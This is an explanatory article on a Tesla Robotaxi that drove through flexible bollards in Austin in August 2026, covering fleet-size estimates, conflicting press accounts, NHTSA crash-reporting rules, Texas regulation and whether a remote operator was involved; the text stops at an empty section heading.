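# The Tesla Robotaxi that drove through bollards in Austin, August 2026

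## Tesla's driverless taxi service in Austin

Robotaxi is Tesla's ride-hailing service, in which a computer drives the cars. It opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a Tesla employee in every car, and Tesla began removing those employees during 2026. On 17 August 2026, a video from one of the cars without an employee appeared on Reddit. The car, a Model Y, had pushed through a row of flexible plastic posts at an Austin intersection. Nobody was hurt. Electrek, in *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ rams through bollards weeks after ‘impeccable’ claim* (2026), noted that less than a month earlier Tesla's head of AI had told investors that the service had an "impeccable" safety record. Tesla was also about to put the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, on the same streets.

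The automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. A safety monitor is a Tesla employee inside the car who can intervene during a ride. A remote operator is a person outside the car who can help it over a data link. An unsupervised ride has no safety monitor in the car, whether or not a remote operator helps.

An "unsupervised" ride may therefore still be supervised remotely. The Next Web pointed out in *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* that someone watching from the pavement would call a ride unsupervised whatever remote staff were doing. Tesla does not disclose how often its remote staff step in, or how many cars each of them covers.

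Tesla sells private owners related software called Full Self-Driving, but they must stay attentive the whole time. For that reason, Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication on city policy, does not count those cars as autonomous. Tesla's ride-hailing service in the San Francisco Bay Area also has a human in the driver's seat. Only some published figures for "the Robotaxi fleet" include the Bay Area cars.

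### From June 2025 to August 2026

Tesla started the service on 22 June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a safety monitor, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Most of the first riders were investors, analysts and influencers invited by Tesla. Several of them posted videos of the cars making mistakes. *U.S. regulators are circling after Tesla’s Robotaxi launch included unexpected behavior* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes one in which the car hesitated at an intersection, entered a lane meant for oncoming traffic and crossed a double yellow line. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal vehicle-safety regulator, contacted Tesla the next day.

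The Verge reported in *Tesla is finally doing unsupervised robotaxi rides* that the monitor in Austin sat in the front passenger seat and had a kill switch. In San Francisco, the monitor sat behind the wheel. An empty driver's seat therefore doesn't prove that an Austin ride was unsupervised, because a monitor could have been in the passenger seat.

On an earnings call in July 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company would probably offer autonomous rides to about half the US population by the end of the year. Insurance Journal's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026) later contrasted this forecast with a fleet of 59 cars. Musk also projected 500 cars in Austin alone by the end of 2025, then cut the number to roughly 60, according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ are not crashing because they are not running*.

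Rides without a monitor began on 22 January 2026. That day, Musk shared a rider's video, and Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, wrote that "a few" cars in the fleet would run this way, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). Some weeks later, Sherwood News found that observers had identified eight such cars in total and had seen only one of them in the previous week. Most Austin riders still had a Tesla employee in the car.

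Tesla extended the service to Dallas and Houston in April. By Electrek's count, each city had one unsupervised car at first and three somewhat later. After a Texas law took effect on 28 May, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began to publish which companies it had authorized for driverless operation, and with how many vehicles. Tesla held authorizations for 42 Model Ys, the first official figure. It had certified the cars itself as "Level 4", the grade on the standard industry scale for a system that needs no human fallback within set limits.

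Less than a week later, on 3 June, Tesla announced that unsupervised Robotaxis were available across the whole Austin metropolitan area. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *特斯拉在奥斯汀推出无安全员自动驾驶出租车服务* (2026) that, according to a presentation by city officials, Tesla had about 50 cars operating in Austin, while Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had more than 250. Tesla's customers often waited over half an hour. Electrek's June figures imply, however, that 12 of the 26 Tesla cars then active in Texas still carried a monitor.

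Miami followed in July, then Tampa and Orlando. By mid-August, Robotaxi was operating without safety monitors in six cities in two states. All the cars were Model Ys; the Cybercab joined them in September, according to Slashdot's *Tesla Launches Steering-Wheel-Free Cybercab Robotaxi In Austin*. The cars operated only inside a geofence, a mapped boundary around the service area. Sources differ on the size of the Austin geofence. Tesla's June announcement included the metropolitan area, but TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* still described the area in August as a fraction of Waymo's. Electrek considered the size largely unimportant because a company can enlarge a geofence without adding cars.

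### How many cars

Tesla does not publish the size of its fleet, and almost every figure traces back to Robotaxi Tracker, a crowdsourced website by Ethan McKanna that also follows Waymo and Zoox. In *Weekly Wait-Time Data Update (Feb 27, 2026)*, McKanna (2026) compared the companies' waiting times and found Tesla's Austin service the most constrained.

The Tesla data comes mainly from customers who use an app that logs their rides automatically. Alvarez (2026) explained in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* that McKanna supplements these logs with other sightings and public information, including the Texas registrations. A car that no app user rides in and nobody reports is left out of the active count, even if it is in use.

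The site uses this material to count cars ever spotted, cars seen in the past seven days, and cars with and without a monitor. Journalists quote whichever count is on the screen. CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Unsupervised Robotaxi Count IS Growing* (2026) and Electrek, for example, drew opposite conclusions from the site within a few weeks of each other in May. The table below gives the main counts for 2026 and what each covers. The last three figures that mention August need some care because they cover overlapping dates and measure quite different things.

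| Date (2026) | Cars | What the number covers | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 May | 39 | Unsupervised cars on the tracker's list, 27 of them in Austin | CleanTechnica |
| Late May | 20 | Unsupervised cars seen in the past seven days, 14 of them in Austin | Electrek |
| 9 June | 59 | Whole fleet in three Texas cities, with or without monitors | Insurance Journal |
| June | 14 | Unsupervised cars seen in the past seven days, all markets | Electrek |
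| July | About 17 | Unsupervised cars in Austin | Electrek |
| Second week of August | 28 | Active unsupervised cars in six markets in Texas and Florida | The Next Web |
| Two weeks to about 19 August | 54 | Different cars in the logged Austin rides, all unsupervised | The Verge |
| 17 August | 143 | Tesla cars on the tracker's Austin list | Alvarez |

The July figure comes from Electrek's *Tesla’s Cybercab is about to launch* (2026), and the figure of 54 comes from The Verge's *Tesla Robotaxis appear to go fully unsupervised in Austin*.

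CleanTechnica's 39 looks like a running total of every car seen without a monitor, while Electrek's 20 includes only cars seen in the latest week, so both can be right. A running total is a poor guide to whether a service is shrinking because it can't fall unless somebody deletes entries. A weekly count can fall because Tesla parks cars or because fewer people with the app take rides.

Tesla's unsupervised fleet in Austin seems to have fallen from 19 cars to 14 and then recovered to about 17, a small net decline. In August, Electrek wrote that the fleet had stalled at about 17 cars, "down from about 25 in the spring", and TechRadar and The Next Web repeated this. The comparison is almost certainly a mistake, because the 25 matches the total for all of Texas. Electrek had reported in late May that Austin had 19 unsupervised cars before the decline, with three more in Dallas and three in Houston.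 The day after its Austin comparison, Electrek gave 25 as the peak across all markets.

Unsupervised rides then became much more common. McKanna told The Verge that the tracker had monitored 170 Tesla rides in Austin over the previous two weeks, in 54 different cars, and that all 170 were unsupervised. "Austin has seemingly stopped supervised rides for a couple weeks now," McKanna said. About 30 more driverless Teslas had been running in Dallas and Houston during the previous week. The Next Web's account is undated, but it mentions Electrek's story of 18 August and places the filming of the bollard clip "two days earlier", so it must have been published on 19 or 20 August. The two weeks therefore include, or very nearly include, the day the clip appeared.

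A week earlier, the same website had shown 28 active unsupervised cars across all six markets. Tesla did not double its fleet in a week. McKanna explained that some of the site's metrics had been lagging and that more unsupervised cars appeared after the data sources were revised. The coverage also doesn't mention that the two counts use different time windows. The tracker's "active" counts normally cover seven days, while the 54 cars were seen over fourteen, and a longer window will include more cars even if the number on the road stays the same.

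Some of the change was real, though, because cars that the tracker had previously marked as supervised were now giving rides without a monitor. Tesla had apparently converted part of its existing fleet. Riders on Reddit and X described the same thing. Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* reproduced one such post, dated 18 August, in which a rider counted a newly spotted Austin plate as "the 94th unsupervised one". That figure is another running total, so it does not contradict the 54. Electrek said on 18 August that the program had been shrinking since spring, but it relied on counts from June and was probably already out of date.

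It seems fair to conclude from the 170 logged rides, none of which had a monitor, that unsupervised rides had become the norm in Austin by mid-August and that at least 54 cars were giving them. If 5% of Austin rides still had a monitor, the chance of finding none in 170 rides drawn at random would be 0.95 to the power of 170, or about 1 in 6,000. Even at 2%, the chance would be only about 3%. A random sample would therefore imply that monitors had almost disappeared from Austin, but these rides weren't drawn at random. Volunteers log them, and Electrek describes those who regularly ride and film the driverless service in Texas as a small handful. If they favour certain neighbourhoods or times of day, they could miss a group of cars that still had monitors. The logs are also thin, at roughly three rides per car in two weeks, and they don't put an upper limit on the size of the fleet.

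The Verge disclosed that McKanna also spent the summer of 2026 as an intern with Tesla's Robotaxi team. The internship raises doubts about the main independent source on Tesla's fleet, particularly because the revision favored Tesla. The figures are still worth using because the riders' posts support them and the state's records loosely agree. Tesla's Texas registrations rose from 42 vehicles in late spring to 181 on 17 August by Alvarez's count, or 186 by Electrek's.

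Registration counts can also mislead, because a company can register a car and leave it parked. By 22 September the Texas list had grown to 476 Teslas, 67 of them Cybercabs. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles*, reported that observers had seen 179 of those cars in the past 30 days, and only 8 carrying passengers in Austin in the past seven days. Earlier that month the Austin count had briefly passed 100. Lambert takes the fall as a sign that the growth was never real. That may be right, but many of the people who had been recording the cars had also left Austin. Lambert mentions that Tesla had invited supporters and influencers to the city for the Cybercab's launch on 3 September, and that they had since gone home.

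## What the video shows

The rider filmed from the front passenger seat, where a safety monitor would have sat, and the driver's seat was empty. The clip is therefore better evidence of an unsupervised ride than footage showing only an empty driver's seat.

Electrek published the first press account. The Model Y turned right at an Austin intersection and ended up in a curb extension, a triangle of road at the corner that flexible posts close off to cars. It stopped at the posts, crept forward, backed up, crept forward again and stood still for a while. Then it pushed through the posts with an audible thud. The passenger said, "It hit em, it hit em," and the car drove on.

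Later accounts add a little about the final push. Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards* says the car tried to drive between two of the posts and hit them. Potter's *Tesla Robotaxi Pushes Through Austin Bollards*, on the car-news site Motor1, says the posts bent as the car slowly went through. None of these writers gave a speed or timed the wait, though Potter wrote of a few seconds of stop and go, and Carscoops of several seconds. The speed must have been low, because the car started from a standstill with the posts just ahead of it.

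It is less clear how the car got into the triangle. Electrek says posts sealed it off, but no press account mentions a collision on the way in. Either the posts left an opening wide enough for a Model Y, or the car brushed one and the reporters didn't notice.

### Gaps in the footage

The clip was posted to Reddit on a Monday, but the ride could have happened earlier. The Next Web's date for the filming may be the date of the post. A difference of a few days would matter little, but if the ride took place in early summer, the video shows older software, from a period when many Austin cars still had monitors.

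The press accounts also don't mention a planned route on the car's screen, so the path the software chose has to be guessed from how the car moved. A remote operator could have been in contact with the car without any sign of it in the cabin, a possibility both Electrek and TechRadar left open.

The damage is also unknown, because the camera was inside the car and none of the reports describes the bumper or the posts afterwards. Potter thought the posts' flexibility had probably limited the damage to scuffed plastic. That is a reasonable guess, but it is based on what such posts are like rather than on an inspection.

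### From Reddit to the press

A user called bladerskb, who often rides in and films Tesla's driverless cars in Texas, posted the clip to r/SelfDrivingCars, a Reddit forum about automated vehicles. The title was "Tesla Robotaxi Rams through several Bollards and keeps going." Electrek reported on it the next day, and most other coverage can be traced to its article.

Potter's article appeared on the morning of 19 August and credits the video to "bladerskb (Reddit) via Electrek". It also repeats Electrek's June fleet count. TechRadar credited Electrek for the location and described the car's movements in almost the same order and words. The Ukrainian broadcaster's site 24 Канал then retold TechRadar's version in *Роботаксі Tesla в'їхало в огорожу, поки компанія розказує про бездоганний показник безпеки* (2026). The retelling adds that the car "suddenly" hit the barrier, although the same article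 describes the car turning several times and backing up first.

In China, 凤凰网 carried *特斯拉Robotaxi在美国撞穿路障后继续行驶* (2026), a piece by the technology outlet 快科技. It attributed the story only to "media reports" but was more careful than most of the English coverage, saying that the footage could not establish why the car went forward or whether it had misread the lane layout.

Some writers evidently watched the clip themselves. Carscoops embedded the video and linked to the Reddit post. *Not quite impeccable*, from the Australian electric-vehicle site The Driven, reports that the car was "pulsing the brakes" before it moved off, a detail missing from Electrek's article. zecar's *Tesla Robotaxi drives into bollards in Austin* (2026), also written for Australian readers, includes this detail and gives the same age for the posts and the same figure of 31 active Robotaxis. One of the two Australian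 articles probably drew on the other, or both drew on the same Reddit comments.

At least eight articles cover the incident, but there is only one piece of footage. None of the eight cites a second video, another witness, an interview with the rider or a comment from Tesla. Their descriptions of the clip can help to settle what the car did on camera, but not what happened before the recording started or outside the frame.

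### The corner

Reddit users provided one check that doesn't depend on the rider's word. They noticed a Texas Orthopedics building in the frame and used Google Maps to find the corner. The medical practice lists three offices, in northwest, central and south Austin, so the users must have matched the street layout as well. None of the press reports names the intersection.

According to Electrek, Google Street View photographs show the posts in place since at least February 2024, two and a half years before the clip appeared. The posts may have been installed earlier. Potter wrote that they had been there "since early 2024", which treats the date of a photograph as the date of installation. The Driven and zecar, relying on Reddit users, reported that the posts had been there for at least three years. That could be true, but neither site cites an image to support it.

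The posts were part of a layout that was already there when the Robotaxi service opened. This rules out the simplest explanation for why the car drove through them, which is that it met new roadworks or a closure the city had put up that week.

An Electrek reader commenting as Doug T looked up the intersection on Google Maps and suggested that the car had gone wrong well before the turn. To reach that position, the reader wrote, it would have had to drive along a shoulder with diagonal cross-hatching "for what looks like a quarter mile", which would take 30 seconds at 30 mph. This is unconfirmed, because the reader inferred the car's path from a map. The car may have crossed into the triangle only at the turn, and footage of the whole approach would show whether it did. Carscoops describes only a botched right turn at a large intersection.

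### A closed lane or a curb extension

Electrek first called the place a "closed-off lane" and later in the article a "curb extension". The Driven also used "closed-off lane", but added that the posts seemed designed to extend the curb further into the road. Carscoops wrote that the posts blocked off the inside corner for pedestrian safety. A closed lane is still part of the road and the authorities may reopen it, whereas a curb extension takes space away from the road, usually to shorten the crossing for pedestrians or to make drivers turn more slowly.

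The *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA)'s national manual on road signs and markings, uses "sidewalk extension" as the preferred term and "curb extension" as an alternative. A city can build one in concrete or mark one on the existing road surface. Markings must include a double solid line that joins the curb. Vehicles may not cross the line, and the area behind it is legally outside the roadway. FHWA recommends posts along the line to make the area easy to see and keep vehicles out.

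Engineers can also close off a corner with a single wide line, to slow or guide traffic where they don't expect pedestrians. There, the marking only discourages driving. Posts can stand beside either kind of line, so the posts don't show which kind the Austin corner has, and none of the press reports describes the line. The corner may also predate the manual's current edition, which came out in December 2023, two months before the Street View photograph.

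"Curb extension" is still the better name. The space is a triangle on the inside of a turn, and it had been closed for at least two and a half years, so it was probably not a temporary lane closure. The coverage doesn't establish that the car entered space reserved for pedestrians. Carscoops may be right that it did, but it gives no source for the purpose of the posts.

### Where the accounts disagree

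The table compares the eight articles on the points where their descriptions differ most.

| Report | Did the car move backwards? | How it left the triangle | Age of the posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electrek | Yes, between two creeps forward | Through the posts | Since at least February 2024 |
| TechRadar | Yes, between two creeps forward | Through the posts | Since at least February 2024 |
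| 凤凰网 | Yes | Through a row of posts | Since at least February 2024 |
| 24 Канал | Yes, after turning several times | Through the posts | Since at least February 2024 |
| Potter | No, it crept forward "instead of backing out" | Through the posts, bending them | Since early 2024 |
| Carscoops | No, it was "unable to reverse out" | Between two posts, hitting them | Since at least February 2024 |
| The Driven | No, it stood still "instead of reversing" | Between two posts, hitting them | At least three years |
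| zecar | No, it stood still and then went forward | Between two posts, hitting them | At least three years |

The four reports that say the car reversed may all rely on Electrek's viewing of the clip, so weighing them equally against the four that do not is misleading. TechRadar's wording follows Electrek's, 24 Канал took its account from TechRadar, and 快科技 was summarizing other media. Potter had Electrek's article available but did not mention the reversing.

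Both versions fit a car that rolled back a little and then stopped. Electrek also wrote that the car couldn't work out how to reverse out of its mistake, so its writer evidently saw a short backward movement, not an attempt to leave the way the car had come. The point of the other four accounts was mostly that the car never backed out of the triangle. Or the car may only have rocked on its suspension as the brakes went on and off, which could look like reversing to someone inside. In all eight accounts, the car leaves forwards, through the posts.

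The video shows that the car didn't reverse out, but not whether something prevented it, such as traffic behind it or a software limit. Carscoops' phrase "unable to reverse out" therefore goes further than the footage supports.

The disagreement over whether the car "recognised" the posts comes partly from confusing the turn with the stop. The Driven wrote that the car turned right while "failing to recognise the row of bollards", and later in the same article that it was able to detect them and stop. Both could be true if the first remark describes the turn and the second the stop. Carscoops made a similar distinction, writing that the car missed the closure as it turned and then seemed to register that it was stuck. zecar and 快科技 both inferred from the stop that the system had registered an obstacle.

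A car that repeatedly stops just short of a row of posts has very probably detected something there. The footage doesn't show how the software classified the posts, or whether it detected them before the car began to turn.

The reports also differ slightly on how many posts the car hit. The Reddit title uses "several", Electrek's article describes the car going straight through a row, and three of the later reports mention two. A car crossing a line of posts at one point would normally hit the two on either side of the gap, so two is more believable for the exit. "Several" would fit if the car had also touched a post on its way in.

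### Posts that bend

FHWA calls posts of this type "tubular markers". FHWA's *Interpretation Letter 8(09)-21 (I)* (2016), a reply to a question about railway crossings, describes them as a flexible, rubberized material that a vehicle can hit without being damaged, and contrasts them with roadside markers on rigid supports. *Chapter 3I. Channelizing Devices Used for Emphasis of Pavement Marking Patterns*, from roundabout-tech's online copy of the national manual, gives a minimum size of 28 inches tall and 2 inches wide for permanent markers. They should be fixed to the pavement, and for use at night they must reflect headlights or have their own lighting.

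Such posts can change how people drive even though they cannot stop a car. *How Austin cut speeds by 20 mph near a neighborhood park* (2026), a case study from NACTO, an association of city transport officials, describes a crossing on Austin's Springdale Road where average speeds were about 35 mph. The city used paint and flexible posts to make drivers shift sideways just before and after a pedestrian island. Average speeds fell to 25 mph northbound and 19 mph southbound because drivers treat the posts as a barrier. The city had earlier replaced a paint-and-post island on the same road with a concrete one.

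Some street-safety advocates consider plastic posts inadequate because cars can drive through them. In 2022, Tesla fired an employee who had posted a video of a Tesla running down plastic posts along a bicycle-safety project in San Jose. Streetsblog SF's *Tesla Autopilot Proves Plastic is Not Protection* (2022) argued from that video that cyclists and pedestrians need concrete. The Austin clip supports the same narrow point about street design, since the posts didn't stop the car.

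"Crash" is a fair word if the reader also learns how slowly the car was moving and what it hit. The car struck fixed objects on a public street and kept going, which would also be a collision if a human had been driving. "Rams", in the Reddit and Electrek headlines, and Carscoops' "bulldozed" suggest speed and force that the accounts of the clip don't support, and Potter's "pushes through" is closer to what those accounts describe.

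The lack of injury or obvious damage is weak evidence that the manoeuvre was safe, because posts of this kind are supposed to give way without harming the car. The event also stayed minor because the car was moving slowly and apparently nobody was standing in the triangle or just beyond the posts. Electrek harshly criticised the car's behaviour but accepted that nobody had been in danger.

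## Crash reporting and the regulators' response

NHTSA relies heavily on companies to report their own automated cars' crashes. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025, six days before Robotaxi opened. The order required Tesla to report the bollard crash if it damaged anything at all, and on the most natural reading a scuff on the car's own bumper would be enough. Tesla had to decide for itself whether the crash met that threshold.

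The current order runs until April 2028. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice published in May, responds to fourteen public comments on the order and leaves it unchanged. NHTSA plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

### What companies must report

The order defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that results, or allegedly results, in "any property damage, injury, or fatality". The definition has no minimum speed or repair cost. NHTSA said it wanted a broad, objective definition so that companies would make fewer subjective decisions about what counts.

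A company must report a crash only if it happened on a publicly accessible road and the ADS was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash. NHTSA chose 30 seconds to allow for handovers between human and automated control. The bollard crash would probably qualify even if a remote operator had taken over once the car was stuck, because press accounts describe a wait of only a few seconds.

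The deadline for reporting a crash depends on how serious it was. A company must report within five calendar days if somebody died or went to hospital for treatment, if a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, if an airbag deployed, or if a vehicle needed towing. Other ADS crashes go into a monthly report, due on the fifteenth of the following month, if the damage will probably exceed $1,000. Below $1,000, the company must still report the crash if its car was the only vehicle involved or if its car struck another vehicle or an object.

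The table applies these tests to the Austin clip.

| Test in the order | The bollard crash |
| --- | --- |
| Publicly accessible road | Yes, a street intersection |
| ADS engaged within 30 seconds of the impact | Almost certainly |
| Impact with a road user or property | Yes, with flexible posts |
| Actual or alleged damage or injury | Probably slight damage, but unconfirmed |
| Grounds for a five-day report | None apparent |
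| Grounds for a monthly report | Yes, if the impact damaged anything |

There is a little room to argue that the crash did not happen on a road. If the corner is a true curb extension, the area behind the line is legally outside the roadway. That would be a weak reason not to report the crash, since the car entered the triangle from a public street and returned to the street through the posts. Tesla also does not seem to read the road condition so narrowly. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) says the crashes Tesla has reported include one in which another car hit a Cybercab in a parking lot.

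### Bent posts and a scuffed car

The main uncertainty is whether the impact caused any damage. It was a crash under the order if a post stayed bent or the bumper was scuffed. If the posts sprang back and the car was unmarked, it was not a crash and Tesla had nothing to report. The $1,000 threshold makes no difference, because the Model Y was the only vehicle involved and it struck an object.

NHTSA deliberately kept small crashes of this kind in its reporting order. The exemption for damage under $1,000 mostly removes cases in which another vehicle hits a stationary automated car. NHTSA considers these "fender bender" reports less useful for finding defects than reports of crashes in which the automated car hit something.

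An allegation of damage is enough to make a crash reportable, even if the company has not confirmed it. In Dallas in September 2026, for example, a Model Y with two riders drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and one rider later claimed to have sought medical care. The federal file lists this as a crash with a fixed object and a minor injury involving hospitalization, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*.

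It is less clear whether anyone alleged damage in the bollard case. The Reddit title and the press coverage alleged an impact, but Motor1's guess about scuffed plastic is a weak allegation of damage. A cautious compliance department might report the crash anyway. Tesla could also have inspected the car, which would show whether it was damaged. The owner of the bollards, probably the city or the state's transport department, would know whether any of them needed repair.

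Tesla has reported contacts at least as minor as the bollard crash. Loynds lists a car that hit an SUV at 0.40 mph, one that hit a pothole at 5 mph, and one that crossed a sidewalk and dropped off the curb at 3 mph. The average speed in Tesla's first 17 Austin reports, which cover July 2025 to March 2026, was 5.9 mph, according to EVwire's archive.

The closest parallel is a September 2025 crash in Austin, in which a Model Y turned into a parking-lot entrance and hit a metal chain at 6 mph. Like the bollards, a chain across an entrance marks a place where cars should not go. Electrek (2026) noted that a Tesla in Dallas hit a chain in the same way eight months later.

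These examples make it likely that Tesla would also report hitting the bollards if it found damage. They don't show how consistently Tesla reports small contacts, because the public file contains only the ones it reported.

The order also does not cover much of what made the clip worrying. If the Model Y had stayed where it stopped at the posts and waited for help, it would not have crashed, and Tesla would have had no duty under the order to report its wrong turn into the closed corner. In May, NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses or of cases where an automated system intervened successfully, saying that this would add to companies' workload. The number of crash reports is therefore a poor measure of how often Robotaxis get lost or stuck.

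### Who decides, and by when

The deadline runs from the day the company has "notice" of a crash. Notice can come from any source, including the car's own data, a customer or a media report, and the company does not need to have verified it. If Tesla learned of the crash in August, when the clip appeared, and the crash caused damage, the monthly report was due on 15 September.

If the ride took place in an earlier month, the public file would list the crash under that month. The reporting deadline could also have been earlier, because the car's data might have alerted Tesla at the time.

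NHTSA accepts crash reports without first verifying each one. Some commenters asked for independent checks, but the agency answered that these would delay information it wants while the evidence is fresh. It compares the reports with police records, media coverage and consumer complaints to look for crashes that companies have left out, so a crash with widely covered video is harder to omit than one nobody filmed.

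A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. These penalties give Tesla a reason to report doubtful cases, but the chance of one over a scuffed bumper is probably small, especially if Tesla could show that it had looked for damage and found none.

The number of reports also limits the attention each one gets. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable ADS crashes a year across all companies, with about 2,615 of them submitted in monthly reports. It estimates that each report takes a company two hours to prepare. A report about the bollards would be routine unless an investigator connected it with others.

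### Looking for the report

NHTSA updates its public crash file monthly, but new crashes usually take a while to appear. In June, for example, an SUV changing lanes hit a Model Y Robotaxi that was waiting at a red light in Austin. Tesla submitted the report in July, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15809* (2026), a copy of the federal entry. By mid-August, journalists were discussing data that included the crash. On the same schedule, a report on the bollard crash submitted in September would have become public around mid-October.

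On the day the clip appeared, Alvarez reported that Tesla's Robotaxis had gone a whole month without causing a crash. Because of the reporting delay, that month ran from mid-June to mid-July, so the clip of an August crash does not contradict the article.

Until spring 2026 the file would have been little help anyway. The order lets companies claim confidentiality for three fields: the software version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. According to Electrek, Tesla was the only ADS operator that withheld every narrative, while Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility all supplied detailed accounts. Tesla later refiled old reports with the narratives included. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-11687*, one of these, covers a 6 mph contact in September 2025 that appears to be the one with the chain, and states that the update describes no new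 incident and only makes the narrative public.

Without the narrative, the other fields would not be enough to identify the bollard crash. The copy of the June entry gives only the month and city, not the day or street. It also lists the time of day, the car's speed and movement, what it collided with, and the type of driver or operator. A matching report would describe a Model Y in Austin that hit a fixed object at a few miles per hour, probably in August. Its narrative should mention a right turn, a stop and a rider. Tesla's narratives often record whether anybody was aboard. The operator field alone is not reliable. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) identifies two reports in which only the narrative revealed that a remote operator had been driving.

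Motorhead, a newsletter by Brad Munchen, counts nine driverless Tesla crashes in NHTSA's data for August, up from three a month between May and July. The count alone does not show whether the bollard crash is one of them, and it is still unclear whether Tesla reported it.

A matching report would be useful mainly for Tesla's own account of the crash, which could give the car's speed, confirm whether the ADS was engaged and mention any remote operator. It would not establish that the ADS was at fault. Tesla writes the narrative, and the copies on Platform Aeronaut carry a warning that involvement in a crash is not a finding of responsibility.

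If the file has no matching report for August, the most innocent explanation is that Tesla found no damage. The crash could also be listed under an earlier month, or the narrative could be too vague to recognize. Or Tesla may have failed to report a crash it should have reported. The report would be missing whether the car was undamaged or Tesla didn't report a scuff, so its absence would be no evidence that the event didn't happen and only weak evidence that Tesla broke the rules. Tesla's inspection records, or a repair order for the posts, would be much better evidence.

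### Texas and Austin

NHTSA, the federal regulator, oversees the safety of vehicles and their equipment, including automated driving software. It does not approve them before they go on the road, as it told Fortune (2025) when the first Robotaxi videos appeared. Texas decides which companies may carry passengers without a driver. Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, requires those companies to hold an authorization from the state's DMV, which can suspend or revoke it. The published list of Tesla's vehicles exists because of this law.

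Austin has much less power over the cars. Under Senate Bill 2205, a state law from 2017, Texas cities may not regulate the operation of automated vehicles. The city can redesign a corner, for example by replacing plastic posts with concrete, but it can't withdraw Robotaxis' permission to operate or make them pass a local driving test.

NHTSA also encourages states to align their crash reporting requirements with the federal ones where they overlap. It acknowledged in May that some states duplicate or add to the federal requirements. One aim of its policy on automated vehicles is to replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state laws. Fewer separate state requirements would spare companies from describing the same crash in several formats. They would also make the federal definition of a crash more important, because an event outside it would be less likely to appear in any official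 record.

### What leads to a federal investigation

NHTSA does not appear to have commented publicly on the bollard crash. It can act on such a video whether or not the company has to report the event. The order states that the agency considers all relevant information about possible defects, including incidents without a crash, and the agency can require a company to answer specific questions.

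NHTSA contacted Tesla about the first Robotaxi videos in June 2025, the agency confirmed to Fortune. Those videos showed several kinds of mistakes within days of a closely watched launch, whereas the bollard video showed one slow collision fourteen months into the service.

Minor crashes can lead to a formal investigation, as they did for another company, Avride, which develops automated cars and offers rides in some of them through Uber. On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, an early stage of a defect investigation, into about 200 Avride vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) for the case, PE26003, cites 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin that caused property damage and one alleged minor injury. A human operator was supervising from the driver's seat in every crash.

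The Avride case began with crash reports filed under the Standing General Order. Investigators watched video of each crash and sorted them by what the cars had done wrong. Some cars changed lanes into other vehicles, some failed to slow for traffic ahead, and some struck stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. NHTSA wrote that this behaviour may show "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence" and may have broken traffic laws.

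Fifteen weeks later, Avride filed a recall of 223 vehicles. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, the recall covers software that might change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance. Avride was to update all the affected vehicles by the end of August. The recall's description does not mention stationary objects, the part of the investigation most relevant to the bollard crash, so it addresses that part less clearly than the lane changes.

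The Avride crashes were also mostly minor, but regulators investigated them because there were enough, with enough in common, to suggest a software problem. One collision with plastic posts would be weak grounds for a similar case against Tesla. The case would be stronger if it included the two collisions with chains and those with poles and dumpsters that Loynds mentions. Investigators would first have to separate out the crashes in which a remote operator was driving, since these provide less evidence of how the ADS handles obstacles.

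Repeated collisions with barriers can lead to a recall. In 2025 Waymo recalled more than 1,200 driverless cars because faulty software had caused them to hit chains, gates and other barriers, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*.

Members of the public can also ask NHTSA to investigate. On 23 September 2026 the agency received a petition alleging that Robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. It opened a review of the petition on 9 October as DP26010, which covers an estimated 1,000 Model Ys and Cybercabs. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) for the case lists only the petitioner's links to three videos as evidence, and it records no crashes or injuries.

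Opening a petition means only that NHTSA will assess the allegation and decide whether to grant or deny the request. This is a lower threshold than the one Avride's crashes met, but three videos and a written request were enough to start a formal review within 16 days. The school-zone allegation describes a repeated behaviour that could endanger children, which gives NHTSA a clearer question to examine than a single clip of a car hitting posts. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Nearly 1,000 Tesla Cybercabs* (2026) describes a separate audit of the Cybercab's compliance with federal safety standards.

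## Whether a remote operator was involved

The clip shows that nobody in the car was driving, but it doesn't show whether the software was driving without remote help. A remote operator could have approved driving through the flexible posts or steered the car through them.

Whose mistake the collision was depends on which of these happened. If the ADS acted alone, the software drove into posts it had just stopped for. If a remote operator was driving, a Tesla employee hit the posts while watching a video feed, and the software's only failure was getting the car stuck. If an operator approved the manoeuvre and the ADS carried it out, both the operator and the software made a mistake.

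### Remote advice and remote driving

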